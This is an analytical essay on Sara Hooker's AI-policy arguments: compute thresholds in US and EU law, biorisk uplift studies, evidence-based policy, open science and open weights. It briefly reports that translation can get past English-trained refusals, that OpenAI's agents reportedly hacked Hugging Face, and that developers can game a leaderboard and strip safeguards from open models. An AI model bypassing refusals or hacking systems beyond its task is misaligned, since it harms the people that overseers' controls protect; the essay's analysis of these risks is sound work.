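California came close to adopting a threshold in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It dealt explicitly with models that change hands. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. An earlier draft also covered models trained with enough compute to match, on common benchmarks, a 10^26 model from 2024. Legislators removed that provision, which was closer to Hooker's idea of judging models by performance.

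Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He asked whether the law should depend on cost and computation or "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos). He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Hooker had made both arguments two months earlier, and her employer, Cohere, had repeated them for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). But Newsom did not cite her, and other critics of the bill were making similar arguments.

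Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite her essay in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested that month, when they conclude that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace both the threshold number and the measure it is based on, which answers her objection to rigid thresholds. In the same passage they cite Heim and Koessler and say that compute may work best as a first filter. They find thresholds based on risk tests promising but ask which tests are trustworthy enough, a difficulty that Hooker's index would also face.

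By then the United States no longer had a federal threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that President Trump revoked the 2023 order, along with many others, in January 2025. This removed both the general and the biological threshold that Hooker had criticised, but did not replace them with any of her alternatives.

Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 address several of the counting problems. Developers must include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, and they can estimate their total from chip usage or from the model's design. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. These rules reduce the gaps for distillation and for models that one company builds and another modifies. They keep the 10^25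 threshold, so Hooker's objection to a fixed number still applies.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The law thus meets Hooker's objection about later training and partly meets her objection about updating.

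SB 53 also specifies the risks it is meant to address, as Hooker had asked governments to do. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The 2023 federal order had named similar dangers, so her complaint that governments had not explained themselves was too sweeping. But neither text explains why those dangers should begin at 10^26 operations.

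New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That version also applied to models distilled from a covered model if the computation cost more than $5 million, which directly addressed the distillation problem. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The signed act, like SB 53, relies on a fixed number of operations.

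The EU threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The Commission can change it, but the Act lacks the feature Hooker most wanted, a formula that would adjust the threshold automatically. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. Ansari also says regulators have no independent technical means of checking the compute figures developers report.

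A US executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that access to test what a finished model can do, which Hooker prefers to counting the operations used to train it.

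## Her case against putting speculative risks first, and for open science

Hooker thinks governments have focused too much on dangers that nobody has yet observed. In the Carnegie Council interview in July 2024, she said that research on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, was important and that some people should be doing it. Her main concern was that the subject had "dominated the conversation" and was perhaps receiving too many resources.

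### Proportion and present harms

Hooker compared existential risk with earthquakes. She said that earthquake research matters but that fewer people work on it than on core biology or medicine. In her view, a society should cover every risk without concentrating so heavily on a few.

The earthquake comparison is a fair argument for proportion, but it doesn't show what the right proportion is. Seismologists can use records of past earthquakes to estimate how often severe ones happen. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so any estimate of their probability is partly a guess. Even the worst earthquake would also leave most of humanity alive, so someone who sees a small chance of extinction from AI could accept Hooker's principle and still want to spend more on preventing it. She gave no figures for how money or researchers were divided between risks, so her claim about resources rests on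 her impression of the field.

Hooker chooses between risks by asking for a viable threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. She found the accounts of harm from existing models much more convincing than those of speculative risks, and named misinformation, poor representation and lack of access. Models can write text that readers cannot tell from a person's. She did not consider this very risky in itself, but thought it became so on social platforms where nobody can trace a message's source. Watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model's output, might catch a teenager who fakes a photo of an acquaintance, but organised groups can easily evade them. On representation and access, she said that models served only English and Chinese well.

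Her essay on compute thresholds, from the same month, adds that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private information from their training data. Both problems occur in models far below the legal thresholds. Hooker also argues that governments have too few technical staff to pursue every danger. If governments name the future risks they are spending on, citizens can object to the priorities and scientists can check whether the chosen measures would help.

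She asks what a model adds to the information already on the internet when she considers biological weapons, but she does not apply that test to misinformation. One of her examples of misinformation, phone calls telling voters that their polling place had moved, involved no AI. She said the new urgency came from AI making it easier to take part, but biosecurity researchers have the same fear about weapons. The better reason to put present harms first is that researchers can observe them in models people already use and can find out fairly soon whether a remedy works.

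### The review of biological risk

In the 2024 interview, Hooker's favourite example of a weak threat model was biological weapons. She said that the relevant knowledge was already on the internet, and that the harder part was getting supplies and making anything work in a laboratory. She conceded that future models might become better than the internet at finding dangerous information.

That December she was the last-named of 13 authors on a review of the evidence, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). They looked for uplift, meaning help beyond what existing tools already give, and found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack.

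In the first, from 2023, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used language models to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 45 participants, working in groups, to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then scored their plans. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a larger comparison using GPT-4, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not specify how many people took part.

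Peppin and colleagues write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. That is true of RAND's and OpenAI's studies, but their own paper lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The studies were also less independent than they look, because one company, Gryphon Scientific, helped with three of the four.

The review's second argument is that a plan is only an early step. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical laboratory skill and a way to release the agent, and none of the four studies tested whether anyone could meet these requirements. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

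How reassuring this is depends on which step AI makes easier. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of would-be attackers can find the information they need, and 1 percent of those can carry out the practical steps. Then 0.8 percent succeed. A model that gave everyone perfect information would raise that only to 1 percent, which is Hooker's point. A model that doubled success at the practical steps would raise it to 1.6 percent. Studies of written plans cannot detect help with the practical steps.

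The review also covers specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the structure of proteins. It says these tools are unreliable outside simulations and limited by scarce data, and it reports no known case of anyone using one to cause real-world harm. Peppin and colleagues call biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and say that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Several of them, including Hooker, worked for Cohere, and one worked for Mistral, both model developers. Most of the others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

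### What a trial with no significant result can show

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. In a small study, chance produces large differences fairly often, so a real effect can go undetected. A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. A study with low power that finds nothing significant has not shown that the effect is zero.

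A later laboratory trial illustrates the problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous exchanges switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on practical tasks requiring skills an attacker might need.

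Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). These results were compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

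Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

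The trial supports Hooker against the strongest claims about the models of 2024 and 2025. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of people with language models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were beginners, the models they used are now more than a year old, and specialised tools have since improved.

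Developers' own ratings moved the other way. Peppin and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2024 judgement that its o1-preview and o1-mini models posed "limited risk" because they could not replace hands-on skill. But in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Hong's participants used models in the Opus 4 series, among others, but the trial was too small to rule out the risks that the two companies were guarding against.

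### Acting before the evidence arrives

If good evidence takes years to gather, a government that waits for it may act too late. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence is also skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper and his colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests demanded more proof in order to delay regulation.

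Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with a model from rules about how they work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting rules, because the reports supply the missing evidence. They cite Hooker and agree that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but they think this matters little for a duty to register, because a mistake only means some extra paperwork for a company.

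This is a strong reply to Hooker's claim in her 2024 essay that fixed thresholds should rest on scientific consensus. The 2023 US order mainly required companies to report, and demanding a consensus first would have delayed the information needed to reach one. But Hooker accepts precautionary policies on climate and public health when governments have weighed the science behind them. Her point about staffing also stands, because Casper and colleagues mostly count the cost to companies, and a government with few AI experts still has to read the reports.

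Casper co-wrote the biorisk review, and the two positions are compatible. Someone can find that today's models add little to what is already on the internet and still want rules that would reveal a change early. Many of the rules he and his colleagues propose, such as incident reporting, would also help governments learn about the present harms that Hooker puts first.

### The Delhi summit and after

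Hooker's complaint about what dominates the conversation was easier to defend in 2024. Biological risk featured at the government AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, Hooker said in NDTV's *Part Of The Prestige* (2026) that earlier summits had been about existential risk and AI as a threat, while this one was about everyday uses, coverage of many languages and practical safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also describes a shift from "AI safety" towards the spread of AI and economic development.

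Hooker added that she cared more about what happened six months after a summit than about its announcements. Seven months later, loss of control was back in the news. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The article also mentions a hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One hack is weak evidence about the likelihood of human extinction, but it is an observed event that investigators can study step by step. By Hooker's standard, governments therefore have more reason to work on the control of AI agents than they had in 2024.

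### Wider participation and neglected languages

Hooker's other main cause is open science, by which she means research that people outside a few rich companies can join, check and build on. In *Prioritize Inclusion* (2023), which looked ahead to 2024, she called for research, training data and people from across the globe. In Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024), she said that Aya's biggest goal was to prompt more bottom-up collaborations.

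She gave two reasons in the July 2024 interview. The first was that breakthroughs tend to come from places that have invested in research. She thought the race to build larger models had committed the field too heavily to one design, and that having more groups in more places would make it more likely that somebody tries something else. The second was that very few people know how to train a large model, so a country that builds one for its own languages also trains engineers. She praised AI Singapore, which was working with neighbouring countries on a regional model.

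Money limits how far this can go. By February 2025, Hooker's lab had awarded more than 150 research grants in 20 countries, worth just over $200,000 in total, according to slides from one of her lectures. That is roughly $1,300 per grant, compared with Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for one training run at the EU threshold. Small grants can support work on data, languages and testing, but they can't fund the test that would settle her argument about missed ideas, which is whether a new design still works at the largest scale.

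The case for addressing language gaps is stronger. Cohere Labs' *The AI Language Gap* (2024) notes that leading models cover only a small share of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. Speakers of the other languages may fall behind as AI becomes part of ordinary economic life, and the models tend to reflect North American viewpoints. The paper recommends that governments fund multilingual research and datasets and encourage developers to share what they know.

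It also argues that the gap makes models less safe for everyone. Developers do most of their safety training in English, as Cohere's *Translating Safety* points out, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. A malicious English speaker can exploit this with just a translation tool. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) extends the argument and treats the gap as a problem for safety policy worldwide. Hooker shares this priority with people worried about catastrophe, since a safeguard against weapons is of little use if it works in only a few languages.

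### Checking the leaderboard

Open science also lets outsiders check how companies measure progress. In April 2025 Hooker and her co-authors published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, the site that ranks models by users' votes. They used records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

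They found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, while no academic laboratory tested any in the months they examined. To see how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, so it came from luck. A developer that can discard its unlucky scores can therefore rank higher without a better model.

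The largest companies also received more of the users' questions, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. In one of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but brought little improvement on other tasks.

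Cohere competes on this leaderboard, and the study began after its researchers noticed the site was showing one of their models less often than rival models. They disclose this, and several co-authors came from universities. The experiment with identical copies is also easy to repeat. But the findings are a problem for Hooker's own proposals. In 2024 she suggested including people's ratings of open-ended answers in a risk index for regulators, and a year later she helped show how developers could manipulate such ratings.

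### Models that nobody can recall

People can take part in research without a model's weights. Volunteers wrote training examples for Aya, and Singh and colleagues audited a leaderboard that included many closed models. But anyone who wants to study a model's internal workings or adapt it freely needs the weights, and Hooker's lab published them for its Aya models.

The main objection is that publication is permanent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, block a customer or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months on hacking tasks, so publication can make a new ability impossible to withdraw soon after it first appears.

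The test Hooker applied to biological risk in 2024 suggests comparing the open model with what people can already get. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, much as someone with a downloaded model could. If such models gave beginners only modest help, publishing a similar one in 2025 would have added little danger from beginners. But the trial did not test experts, and people can later combine the same weights with better tools. The decision to publish therefore depends on what a model will make possible for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Peppin and colleagues say their findings do not settle the matter for future models.

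"Harm is adversarial, as soon as you identify one pattern, it changes," Hooker told NDTV in Delhi in February 2026. She wanted models that adapt to new patterns as they appear. Open weights make this harder, because a developer can update a model it hosts but cannot make people update copies they have downloaded. In the same interview, she presented "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, as a counterweight to global misuse such as surveillance and disinformation. For a government that wants such control, the permanence of open weights is an advantage, because no foreign company can later take the model away.
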